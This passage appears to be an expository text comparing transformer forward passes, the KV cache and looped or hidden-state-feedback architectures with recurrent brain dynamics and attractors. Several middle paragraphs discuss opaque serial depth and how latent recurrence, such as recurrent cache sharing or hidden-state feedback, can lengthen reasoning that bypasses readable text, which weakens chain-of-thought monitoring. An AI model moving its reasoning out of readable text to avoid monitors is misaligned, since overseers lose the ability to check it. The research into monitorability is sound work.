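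R(t, l) = { (t′, l′) : t′ < t and l′ < l }

Layer 5 at position 101 can read the vectors from layers 0 to 4 at the 100 earlier positions, or 500 vectors. By then the model has computed 8,100 vectors for those positions, so layer 5 cannot read the other 7,600. It can use a result from layer 30 only if the model has expressed that result in a token.

The restriction makes training fast. The whole text is available during training, so the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2 at all positions, and so on. If layer 5 needed the output of layer 30 from the previous position, the hardware would have to finish each position before it started the next. A model generating text has to work token by token anyway, and Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction has no benefit then.

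### Loops in cortex, and the first sweep

Cortex has no such ordering. The visual areas form a rough hierarchy, but most areas that send axons to a higher area also receive axons back from it, and cells within an area excite and inhibit their neighbours. A cell in the first visual area may initially respond to an edge in its small patch of the image, and tens of milliseconds later its firing may also reflect whether the edge belongs to an object or the background. Tracing that cell's inputs backwards eventually leads to the same cell at an earlier moment.

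Recurrent processing in cortex is also acyclic when spread out over time, because no cell affects its own past. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps can be redrawn as ten copies, each feeding the next. Cortex therefore differs from a forward pass in how long the chain of dependent steps can become. In cortex the chain keeps growing for as long as the animal looks at the picture, while a forward pass ends at the last layer.

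The first sweep of object recognition is closer to a forward pass. In a 1996 experiment, people saw photographs for 20 milliseconds each and reported whether they contained an animal. Electrical recordings from the scalp began to differ between photographs with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. If the signal crosses roughly ten stages of neurons in that time, each stage has about 15 milliseconds, enough for a cell firing 100 times a second to produce one or two spikes. That leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth between stages.

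Later recordings in monkeys, however, showed that activity in the highest visual area took about 30 milliseconds longer to identify the object in hard images than in easy ones. This suggests that recurrent activity helps with hard images. Cortex is therefore most like a forward pass during a quick look at an easy picture.

### The loop along the token axis

A transformer that generates text also has a loop outside the stack of layers, because each sampled token becomes part of the next input. The surrounding program stores each attention layer's keys and values for earlier positions in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute those positions for every new token. The pass for a new token computes one new vector per layer, compares the token's queries with the cached keys, and adds the token's keys and values to the cache.

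In a standard transformer, each new token adds to the cache without overwriting earlier entries. Older recurrent networks overwrite a fixed-size state at each step, so early information survives only if every later update preserves it.

The cache can carry a lot of information from one token to later ones. If each of the 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values, every token adds 163,840 numbers. But the keys and values from layer 30 enter the computation for later tokens at layer 30, so they can affect only that layer and the ones above it. Only the sampled token carries information from the higher layers back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries just under 17 bits at most (log₂ 128,000). The final vector from which the model derived it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits of storage, so encoding the full vector would take nearly 3,900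 tokens.

Both figures are upper bounds. Nobody knows how much of the vector's storage a model uses, and a token carries almost no information when the preceding text makes it almost certain.

Feeding each generated token back into the model allows more serial computation. When a transformer with L layers processes a prompt, the longest chain of dependent layer computations has L steps, however long the prompt is. When the model generates T tokens, each forward pass can depend on the token produced by the previous one, so the chain can reach L × T steps. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 80,000 steps instead of 80.

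All of this extra depth comes from having to choose each token before computing the next. If a researcher feeds the finished transcript to the same model as a prompt, a single pass reproduces all the activations, apart from rounding differences, in a chain of 80 serial steps, because the model no longer has to work out which tokens to write.

"Layer" is an imprecise unit, since an attention layer does more than a matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts operations on at most two numbers. Adding up 4,096 numbers then has a depth of 12, because pairs can be added in parallel and each round halves how many numbers remain. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points, which in a standard transformer are the tokens.

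Google's Gemma 3 27B has a calculated upper bound on depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text, so doubling the text adds only 20. A recurrent network's depth grows in proportion to L + T, where L is the number of layers, because a path can move along the text as well as up the layers. A long prompt therefore gives an older recurrent network a long hidden chain of computation but adds little to a transformer's, so the recurrent network is closer to a brain in this respect.

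Some looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times per token, overwrite cache entries instead of only adding new ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI uses looping in part of its model Astra. In an informal forum post, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) describes a memory-saving scheme with ten repetitions and five cache slots, in which the sixth repetition overwrites the first one's entry. The first repetition at the next token can then use late results from the previous token, so the hidden chain of computation grows with the text. OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works.

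### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Complexity theorists compare transformers with circuits to study what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input grows. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, and each gate can check whether enough of its many inputs are on. In NC¹, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers within TC⁰ if they answer without a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer.

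*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions such as (3 + 4) × 2 − 5, modulo a prime number. It considers transformers in which the number of bits per activation grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the width of the vectors, there is a length of expression that no such transformer can handle in one pass. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed width can handle every length if it may write out the intermediate steps.

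A shell game shows why writing out intermediate steps helps. The model reads a long list of swaps among five cups in a row and has to name the final order. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so under the same assumptions no fixed stack can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. It becomes easy if the model writes down the current order after each swap, because the next step then needs only that order and one more swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders, which take less than 7 bits to record, so the single 17-bit token fed back to the bottom of the stack could hold the whole state.

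Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general result in 2023. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes it as showing that the gain from chain of thought depends on the number of intermediate steps, and that polynomially many steps let log-precision transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In a related result, Li and colleagues showed that chain of thought lets transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to their length. Proofs of this kind typically use the generated tokens to record the state and tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and simulate it one step at a time.

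These theorems cover all input lengths at once, so they do not rule out that an 80-layer model evaluates every expression its users will ever type. They also show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Logarithmic precision also differs from practice, because it gives activations more bits as the text gets longer, whereas real models use a fixed number.

Whether a transformer can compute something can also depend on its type of attention. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) overstates a 2020 proof by citing it as showing that transformers of any size cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). The proof covers hard attention, in which a head selects positions outright instead of averaging over them, and it extends to ordinary attention only under smoothness assumptions. Parity lies in TC⁰, and other researchers have since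 built a transformer with ordinary attention that computes it.

A neuroscientist who knows what a model could compute using a transcript still doesn't know how the model works. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a language model would need billions of chain-of-thought tokens to simulate one step of reasoning in a brain of 80 billion neurons by the generic Turing-machine route. Kosowski and colleagues work for a company that promotes a rival architecture, but their estimate fairly illustrates that two systems can be capable of the same computations without sharing any mechanism that would let an explanation of one apply to the other.

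### Reasoning traces and hidden-state feedback

Developers now rely heavily on the token loop. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that open-weight models have gained layers only slowly in recent years, and that developers have increased computational depth mainly by letting models reason in text for longer. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 800,000 layer steps in sequence. Such a model is feedforward when it produces a single token, but the term poorly describes how it reaches its answer.

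Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless give the whole trace the same opaque depth as one pass, because every long path in it goes through text. They count text as a readable point if the model first learned its tokens from human-made material, even if later training has garbled the way it uses them. A researcher can therefore use their number to see where the recurrence runs, but not to judge whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

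*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens together and refines them over repeated steps. The model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable standard model if the information passed between steps counts as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

Some recent designs let the recurrence bypass the text. Wang and colleagues feed the final vector of the previous token (its hidden state) back into the bottom of the stack, together with the new token:

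input(t) = W_H h(t−1, L) ⊙ σ( W_G e(t) )

Here e(t) is the vector for the sampled token, the W's are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the first part is (2, −1, 4) and the token produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the stack receives (1.8, −0.5, 0.4). The token controls how much of each entry of the old state gets through. Every layer, including the lowest, now has access to what the full stack computed for earlier tokens.

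Wang and colleagues stress that this does not lengthen the longest chain, which was already L × T. It widens the return channel from 17 bits to thousands of numbers, and the chain no longer has to pass through text. The longest stretch without readable steps therefore grows from L to L × T. Their one-billion-parameter models matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the computation had moved out of the text, though Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

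A vector from an earlier block may be better to send back than the final one. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, tried each block of layers in turn as the source and got the best predictions from block 7 of 8 in one model and block 8 of 10 in another. They suggest that the final state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives as input anyway. The differences were small, and each came from a single training run.

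They then built models in which each attention or MLP step can use the previous token's outputs from the same depth or deeper. This lowered the prediction loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats at three model sizes, so the models gave the correct token about 2% more probability on average. This modest gain indicates that a standard transformer's deep layers compute useful information that the next token's shallow layers cannot access.

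### Tracing a circuit and naming an axis

The acyclic graph makes circuits easier to trace. A researcher working backwards from the last position of a 100-token prompt meets at most 8,000 layer outputs and always ends at the token vectors. In cortex, the researcher would have to cut loops and choose a moment in time at which to stop. In this respect, a forward pass fits the Sherringtonian template better than most of the brain does, and it resembles the reflexes that Sherrington started with.

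The number of routes a signal can take through the network is finite but too large to manage. Each of the 80 layers has an attention step and an MLP step, and a signal can go through each step or skip it via the residual stream. That makes 2¹⁶⁰ routes, about 10⁴⁸, at a single position, so circuit researchers have to leave out nearly all of them.

Explaining a reasoning trace requires a separate circuit for each token that matters, and an account of how those circuits connect through the cache and through the tokens themselves. The connections through tokens are all-or-nothing. A small change in activity may leave the sampled token the same and have no effect through that connection, or it may change the token and alter everything the model writes afterwards.

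On the Hopfieldian side, a trajectory along the depth axis has L steps, each with its own rule. The token axis looks more like a dynamical system because the same weights apply at every step, but the next vector depends on the whole cache, not just on the previous vector. The state that determines what can happen next is therefore the entire text so far, and a trajectory with one vector per token shows only part of it.

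*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) is an example of how easily the token and depth axes get mixed up. Anderson recorded the final-layer vector at each token in more than 25,000 reasoning traces from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In each trace, these vectors form a path from token to token. The average cosine between consecutive steps was about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics alike, so the paths zigzag. Anderson interprets this as a sign that attention and MLP layers pull in opposite directions. But he measured the zigzag along the token axis, while those layers alternate along the depth axis.

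The value is also close to what unrelated points would produce. The steps h(t+1) − h(t) and h(t+2) − h(t+1) both contain h(t+1), with opposite signs. If the points are independent and have variance s², the average product of the two steps is −s² and the average square of each step is 2s², so the cosine is about −0.5 without any oscillating mechanism.

Anderson's path is also hard to treat as dynamics because it follows the final layer's output. The cache holds keys and values computed from the input to each layer, so in a standard transformer the final layer's output is not available to later tokens through attention. Each point on the path affects the next only through the sampled token, which carries at most 17 bits. In a monkey's motor cortex, the activity at one moment helps produce the activity at the next through the synapses. A path through a middle layer would be closer to this, because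 a middle layer's output does affect later tokens through attention, although only in the layers above it.

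## Fixed points and attractors in recurrent networks and in transformers

The Hopfieldian claim that representations are basins of attraction requires a system that settles into particular states. A system settles through repeated updates, but each layer of a transformer acts only once in a forward pass. Researchers have a standard method for finding the states that a recurrent network settles into, and its assumptions show how much of the claim can apply to a transformer.

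### Finding the states that stay put

A fixed point is a state that an update rule maps to itself. For the rule x → 0.5x + 1, the fixed point is 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. Applying the rule repeatedly from 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and from 0 it gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Both sequences approach 2, so 2 is also an attractor.

The rule of a recurrent network with hundreds of units is too complicated to solve by algebra. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a numerical search for its fixed points in 2013. Let F(h, x) be the state that follows h when the input is x. The search holds x constant and looks for minima of

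q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

This is half the squared length of the step the network would take from h, so it is zero at a fixed point. For the halving rule, the step at h = 10 is −4, so q is 8. At h = 2, q is 0.

The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. For example, the rule h → h + h² + 0.01 has no fixed point, because each step increases the state h by at least 0.01. But the state still takes 27 steps to get from −0.5 past 0.5, and it spends most of them close to 0. A network can use a slow point as a memory if the task ends before the state drifts away.

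The next step is to linearise, which means to replace the rule near the point h* by a matrix J:

F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ

Here δ is a small displacement. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks displacements along certain directions. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves a displacement at every step, while an eigenvalue of 0.9 reduces it to 1% in 44 steps. With an eigenvalue of 1 the displacement persists, and with 1.1 it grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. If all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the fixed point is an attractor. If some are smaller and others larger, it is a saddle, which draws states in along some directions and pushes them away along others.

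One of Sussillo and Barak's test networks received occasional pulses on three input lines and had to remember whether the latest pulse on each line was positive or negative. That makes eight possible memories, and they found eight attractors. Saddles between the attractors channelled the state from one memory to another when a new pulse arrived. Nobody designed this arrangement, and it accounts for how the network does the task, with no need to explain each unit separately.

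### A line in sentiment networks, two endpoints in mice

In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks they had trained to read a review one word at a time and judge whether it was positive or negative. They found many approximate fixed points, arranged roughly along a line. At each point, one eigenvalue was close to 1, with its eigenvector pointing along the line, and displacements in most other directions died away quickly.

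A line attractor of this kind can keep a running total. If "excellent" moves the state two steps towards the positive end and "slow" moves it one step back, the state stays at +1 through any number of neutral words, and a readout at the end of the review uses that position to classify it. The networks had hundreds of units, but the state's position along the line described most of what they did.

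*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes the search for fixed points in networks of this type in more detail. The search started from 10,000 states that the networks had visited while classifying reviews, with the input set to zero. In a real review, a word arrives at every step, so the fixed points describe what the network would do if the words stopped. The method is therefore an idealisation even for recurrent networks. It works for them because the effect of a word is easy to express as a push away from one of these fixed points.

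The method has other limits. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers choose the speed threshold for slow points subjectively. A linear approximation also holds only near its fixed point, so it cannot describe a region with several isolated fixed points or the transitions between them. For example, the eigenvalues at each of the eight memories would not, on their own, predict which memory a given pulse leads to.

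Experimenters don't have the rule F for a brain, so they have to test for attractors by perturbing the activity and watching what it does next. Steady activity alone does not prove there is an attractor, because a steady input from elsewhere could be maintaining it. Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues ran such a perturbation test in mice in 2019. The mice received a cue, waited through a delay, and then licked left or right. During the delay, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a region that prepares such movements, moved towards one of two endpoints, one for each direction.

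Inagaki and colleagues used light to disturb the activity briefly during the delay. The activity usually returned to the endpoint it had been heading for, but occasionally it went to the other endpoint, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. A line attractor like the one in the sentiment networks would have kept the displacement, since every position on the line is about as stable as its neighbours. Two separate attractors explain both the recoveries and the complete switches.

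The cells that track a mouse's heading keep to the same ring of activity patterns when the animal is asleep and its head is still, so the ring does not depend on seeing landmarks. Such evidence makes it reasonable to treat some brain states as attractors, but it comes from a few well-studied circuits and does not show that every representation is an attractor.

### What the method needs, and what a stack of layers provides

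Fixed-point analysis requires the same update rule at every step, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. A researcher could still run the search on a single layer. F(h) − h is then what that layer adds to the residual stream, and a minimum of q is a vector to which the layer adds very little, though the next layer may add a lot to the same vector.

Fixed-point analysis also requires the input to stay constant. A transformer partly meets this requirement because no new text enters between layers, whereas a recurrent network receives new words as it reads a review. But the vector at one position also receives information through attention from earlier positions, whose vectors change from layer to layer. A researcher can avoid this problem by treating the vectors at all positions as one state, but the resulting space is much larger. With 100 positions and 4,096 numbers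 at each, it has 409,600 dimensions.

A third requirement is enough time. After 32 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves 3% of a displacement, and one of 0.99 leaves 72%. The near-permanent memory in the sentiment networks needs eigenvalues even closer to 1, and 32 layers are too few to distinguish such a memory from slow decay. About 32 layers would be enough for fast convergence if every layer applied the same rule.

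The last requirement is that the state returns after a push. Researchers can test this very precisely in a transformer by changing an activation and continuing the pass, but they have to specify what the state returns to. In Inagaki's mice, the activity came back to an endpoint. In a transformer, researchers usually compare the disturbed state with the state at the same layer in an undisturbed run, and the two states can approach each other while both keep changing.

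One attention step is mathematically equivalent to one update of a modern Hopfield network, a type of attractor network. But a transformer makes that update only once before moving on to different weights.

### Drawing together without an attractor

Runs of a network can approach each other without an attractor. Suppose a tiny network has four different layers, each applied once, which compute 0.5x + 1, 0.5x − 3, 0.5x + 4 and 0.5x in that order. From 10, the state goes to 6, 0, 4 and 2. From 0, it goes to 1, −2.5, 2.75 and 1.375. The gap between the runs halves at each layer, from 10 at the start to 0.625 after the last layer.

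The fixed points of the four rules are 2, −6, 8 and 0, so no state remains unchanged under all four. A researcher who saw only the final values might still conclude that the network has an attractor near 2. But a fifth layer identical to the second would send the two runs to −2 and about −2.3, which are closer together than before but farther from 2.

This property is called contraction. It corrects small errors, a benefit people associate with attractors, because a disturbance in an early layer fades by the last. It does not provide memory in the sense of a state that holds itself in place. Mathematicians also define attractors for rules that change over time, as moving targets that all runs approach, but those definitions rely on an unlimited past or future, which a finite stack of layers lacks.

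Eigenvalues also lose much of their meaning when each rule acts only once. Take two rules for a pair of numbers:

A: (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y)
B: (x, y) → (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y)

Both eigenvalues of each rule are 0.5. If A is repeated, the state (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and eventually shrinks to zero. If A and B alternate, (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.1), and it grows about 4.5-fold with each further pair of steps. Two rules that would each shrink every displacement in the long run can therefore expand one when they alternate. Whether a whole stack of layers contracts depends on the product of the layers' matrices, not just on the eigenvalues of each one.

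### Evidence from trained transformers

In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts applied the dynamical approach to the residual stream of a Llama model. They treated layers as time steps and plotted the stream's path in a low-dimensional space. The path curved, and in the lower layers displaced states tended to return towards it, somewhat as they would near an attractor. They also described individual coordinates of the stream as tracing unstable periodic orbits.

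Contraction would also make displaced states return, so their return doesn't establish an attractor. The orbits are harder to interpret because a periodic orbit is a cycle that repeats under a fixed rule, but a coordinate that loops during one pass is updated by a different rule at every layer.

In 2024 Jett Janiak and colleagues found what they called stable regions in the residual stream. They blended the activations from two prompts in varying proportions, inserted the blend at an early layer, and measured the output. The output hardly changed over a wide range of proportions, then changed sharply over a narrow range. Similar prompts tended to fall in the same region, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size.

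A single steep function can create stable regions like these, where many starting points lead to much the same result, as they do in a basin of attraction. The function tanh(5x) maps 0.4 to 0.96 and 0.8 to 1.00, nearly removing the difference between them, and maps −0.05 and 0.05 to −0.24 and 0.24, widening the gap. It makes two categories in one step, with no settling. The stable regions therefore support the Hopfieldian interest in how a space divides up, but they neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about attractors.

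Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured contraction more directly in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the matrix J for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. At every depth, some directions expanded. In the middle layers of Llama, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1. About 98% came in complex conjugate pairs, so most of a layer's effect on a displacement includes rotation.

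They then multiplied the matrices to follow a displacement through the whole stack, and summarised the result by its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

The σ's are singular values, the factors by which the product stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. In Llama, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so it was already low in the untrained stack and training reduced it about eightfold.

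Fernando and Guitchounts read the Llama result as showing that only about seven directions survive. But effective rank depends only on how much directions are stretched relative to one another. If one direction stretches tenfold and another keeps its length, the effective rank is 1.06, although neither has shrunk. A few strongly amplified directions are therefore enough to produce a low value, and that amplification would be the opposite of convergence. The narrowing was steepest in the early layers, where the 2025 study had seen attractor-like behaviour, so the two results may reflect the same process.

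In Llama, the eigenvalues alone did not account for the narrowing. When Fernando and Guitchounts kept each layer's eigenvalues but removed the part of the matrix through which one direction feeds into another, as y feeds into x in rule A, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

A serious limitation of their calculation is that they gave each layer only one token vector. With nothing else to attend to, an attention head gives that token all its weight, so the matrices leave out every influence between positions. The layers could behave differently on a real prompt.

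### What attention pulls together

Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues have developed the most complete theory of convergence across layers, in a series of papers beginning in 2023. They treat tokens as particles on a sphere and attention as a force between them. Because each token moves towards a weighted average of the others, the tokens tend to cluster as depth increases, and under some conditions they all converge to one point.

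For example, if two tokens start at 0 and 4, and each layer gives each token three quarters of its own value plus one quarter of the other's, they move to 1 and 3, then to 1.5 and 2.5. The gap halves each time because every layer applies the same rule. A later layer that subtracted the other token's value would drive them apart.

The 2023 theory assumes that the weights are the same at every layer, and its basic form has no MLPs. Some real models meet the first condition. One is ALBERT, a language model from 2019, and Geshkovski and colleagues saw its tokens cluster. For most other transformers, the theorem shows only what would happen if the same attention layer were applied repeatedly.

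*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) adds the missing MLPs to the particle picture and measures their effect in six models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. Attention often made the directions of the token vectors more alike, and the MLPs often spread them out again. The movement caused by attention alone also differed considerably from the full movement. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, the average discrepancy was 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.63 in Llama. Attention therefore does tend to cluster tokens, but other parts of the network counteract this.

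Mudarisov and colleagues also looked for fixed points, with the length of the vector left out so that only its direction u counts. A direction stays put if the update points along it:

Vu + Φ(u) = ρu

Here V is a simplified form of the effect of attention, Φ is the MLP, and ρ is a number. The paper reports 111 candidates in four small models that approximately met this condition. Of these, 91 were saddles, 11 were repelling in every direction, and 9 were attractors. A second count covers 140 candidates, of which 116 look like saddles and 8 like attractors. The paper notes that the labels in the second count describe the neighbourhood of approximate solutions and do not prove stability.

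High dimensionality helps explain why attractors are scarce. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a point is an attractor only if it pulls states in along every direction, and one expanding direction makes it a saddle. The more basic difficulty is that the equation contains only one V and one Φ, so each candidate is a direction that would persist if a single block acted repeatedly. In the real model, the next block has different candidates. Mudarisov and colleagues describe their analysis as local and conclude that the stream passes through this landscape without settling.

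### A fixed point inferred from a plateau

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, make a stronger claim, that a trained stack of MLP blocks converges to a fixed point and that attention moves it. An MLP block computes x + f(x), so at a fixed point x* the block adds nothing: f(x*) = 0. With attention in front of the MLP, the fixed point shifts by approximately

δ = −M⁻¹(a + b)

where a is what attention adds at the old fixed point, b is what the MLP then adds, and M measures how their combined addition changes as the state moves. Suppose f(x) = 1 − 0.5x, which gives the halving rule with its fixed point at 2, and suppose attention always adds 0.4. The MLP then receives 2.4 and adds −0.2, so a + b is 0.2. M is −0.5, and the shift is 0.4. The new rule is 0.5x + 1.2, and its fixed point is indeed 2.4.

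If M is close to zero in some direction, the shift becomes very large and the approximation fails. Haggi-Mani and Rish expect this to happen for text with long-range structure, where attention is useful.

Their derivation iterates one block n times, as fixed-point analysis requires, but in their experiments they ran ordinary passes through six-layer toy models in which each layer had its own weights. The inputs were artificial sequences of 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 16. They acknowledge that one iteration corresponds to one layer only if neighbouring layers are nearly alike, and they infer the fixed point from a plateau where the representations at successive layers are very similar.

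The similarity measure can miss continued change because it compares only how the examples lie relative to one another. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the score would still be perfect. The reported results also show continued change. In the transformer trained on short-range sequences, the difference between neighbouring layers falls to 0.001 after layer 2 and to 0.000 from layer 3 on, but the effective number of dimensions continues to drop, from 11.6 after layer 2 to 2.7 after layer 6. On long-range sequences, the transformer never cleanly stabilised.

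They also disturbed the first symbol and tracked the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. In the MLP stack trained on long-range sequences, the difference shrank to about a third in roughly two layers. In the transformer this took between 1.3 and 6.8 layers, depending on the type of disturbance, and the upper figure exceeds the number of layers in the network. These results are evidence that attention lets some information persist for longer. But they measure only the gap between runs, as in the example of the four rules, and don't show whether both runs settle at the same fixed point.

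### Looped layers bring fixed points back

Fixed-point analysis applies again when a transformer repeats the same block. For example, if the output of the last of the four rules goes back into the first, each pass through all four computes x/16 + 1.375. Starting from 10, successive passes give 2, 1.5 and 1.469, and starting from 0, they give 1.375, 1.461 and 1.466. Both runs approach 1.467, which is now an attractor, although it is not a fixed point of any of the four rules.

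Some models have a fixed point by definition. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. Such a model has one block f, and its output for an input x is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

A root-finding algorithm can search for this state directly, without running the block hundreds of times. Training requires only the derivative of the solution with respect to the input, which is (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x evaluated at the solution. For example, if f = 0.5z + x, the solution is z* = 2x, and the formula gives its derivative, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

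Looped transformers run their block a limited number of times, so whether they converge has to be tested. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran each of four such models for 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems and measured how far the state at each loop was from the final state. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to a looped design all converged quickly, but Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

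The block in each of these models contains several layers, and the state can differ from one layer to the next. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole block has reached a fixed point, each layer inside it has reached one of its own. In the loop of four rules, the state goes from 1.47 to 1.73, −2.13, 2.93 and back to 1.47. It changes after every rule, but measuring it once per loop would show no change. The attention patterns settle too, because the same weights receive the same vectors on every loop.

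What separates the models that settle from the one that drifts seems to be mainly how they use the original input. Three of the models feed it back in at the start of every loop. The update then has the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

where e is the input, A and B are matrices, and R collects the nonlinear parts. If R is ignored, the state can converge only if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. In the converted Llama, the largest was 0.48, which would reduce an error to below 1% in about seven loops. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix, its eigenvalues are exactly 1, and nothing in the linear part pulls the state back.

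Repeating the input at every step also preserves its effect on the result. If the input only set the initial state, a loop that converged to the same point from every start would erase it. With x → 0.5x + e, where e is the input, the state converges to 2e from any start, so an input of 1 leads to 2 and an input of 3 leads to 6. The initial state, which is random in Huginn, doesn't affect the result.

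Other design choices also affect stability. In networks with random weights, Ouro's way of rescaling its vectors made the loop unstable even when Blayney and colleagues added the repeated input. The linear argument does not strictly cover Huginn, which rescales the stream itself. To isolate the effect of stability, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with a single number in place of A. With that number at 0.25, the model remained stable far beyond the 16 loops used in training. At 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

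Even in the stable models, not every token's state converges. Earlier work on Huginn had found tokens whose states circled or drifted steadily instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in about 0.02% of tokens without a system prompt and 0.14% with a long one. They chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact rates depend on them.

These models therefore have fixed points that Sussillo and Barak's method could find, though the results would look different from those in the sentiment networks. There, one line of fixed points explained how the network handled every review, because the researchers could set the input to zero and treat words as brief pushes. A looped transformer that receives its whole prompt on every loop has a different rule for each prompt, and so a different fixed point. To explain the model's behaviour in general, researchers would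 have to find what these points have in common. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling into a fixed point helps a model to reason or restricts it.

### Cycles in generated text

Even a standard transformer applies the same weights at every step along the token axis. If the program always picks the most probable token and keeps only the latest C tokens, the text must eventually enter a repeating cycle. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only 128,000 to the power C different windows, and once a window recurs, everything after it recurs too. This argument puts no useful limit on the cycle's length, since even a two-token window has about 16 billion possible states.

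In practice, language models that always choose the most probable continuation often fall into short cycles, repeating the same phrase. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition, so the repetition reinforces itself, as an attractor would. In most of these cases, though, the text keeps growing and the earlier tokens remain available to the model, so the full state never recurs even though the words do. Random sampling can also break the cycle.

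A 2025 study by Zhilin Wang and colleagues provides a cleaner case. They asked language models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on, applying the same rule each time to the latest version only. The versions tended to fall into a cycle of two, with every second paraphrase nearly the same. This pattern persisted when the researchers made the sampling more random or alternated between models, which is some evidence that the text returns to the cycle after a disturbance.

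Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a looser example. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a task, their conversations usually drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes, which Anthropic called an attractor state. But each copy could still read the earlier messages, and similar endings alone do not show that a conversation would return to these themes after someone changed the subject. The paraphrasing cycle meets more of the requirements for an attractor, but it is a cycle of texts. Researchers found it by reading the output, and the activations inside each forward pass could follow a different path through the layers every time without settling.

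## Neuroscience methods for population activity applied to language models

Most methods that neuroscientists use on population activity work whether or not the activity settles into an attractor. They start from a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each stimulus or moment. A researcher can build the same kind of table from a transformer's activations, with a row for each prompt, token or layer, and run the same analysis. The results may mean something different, though, because a transformer has no trial noise, its activation coordinates can differ enormously in size, and its layers are not moments in time.

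### Principal components and concept directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in such a table, ordered by how much the rows vary along them. In brain recordings, part of the variation is noise, so researchers average over repeated trials and often discard the directions with the least variation. In a transformer, all the variation comes from differences between prompts, so a direction with little variation may be as meaningful as one with a lot.

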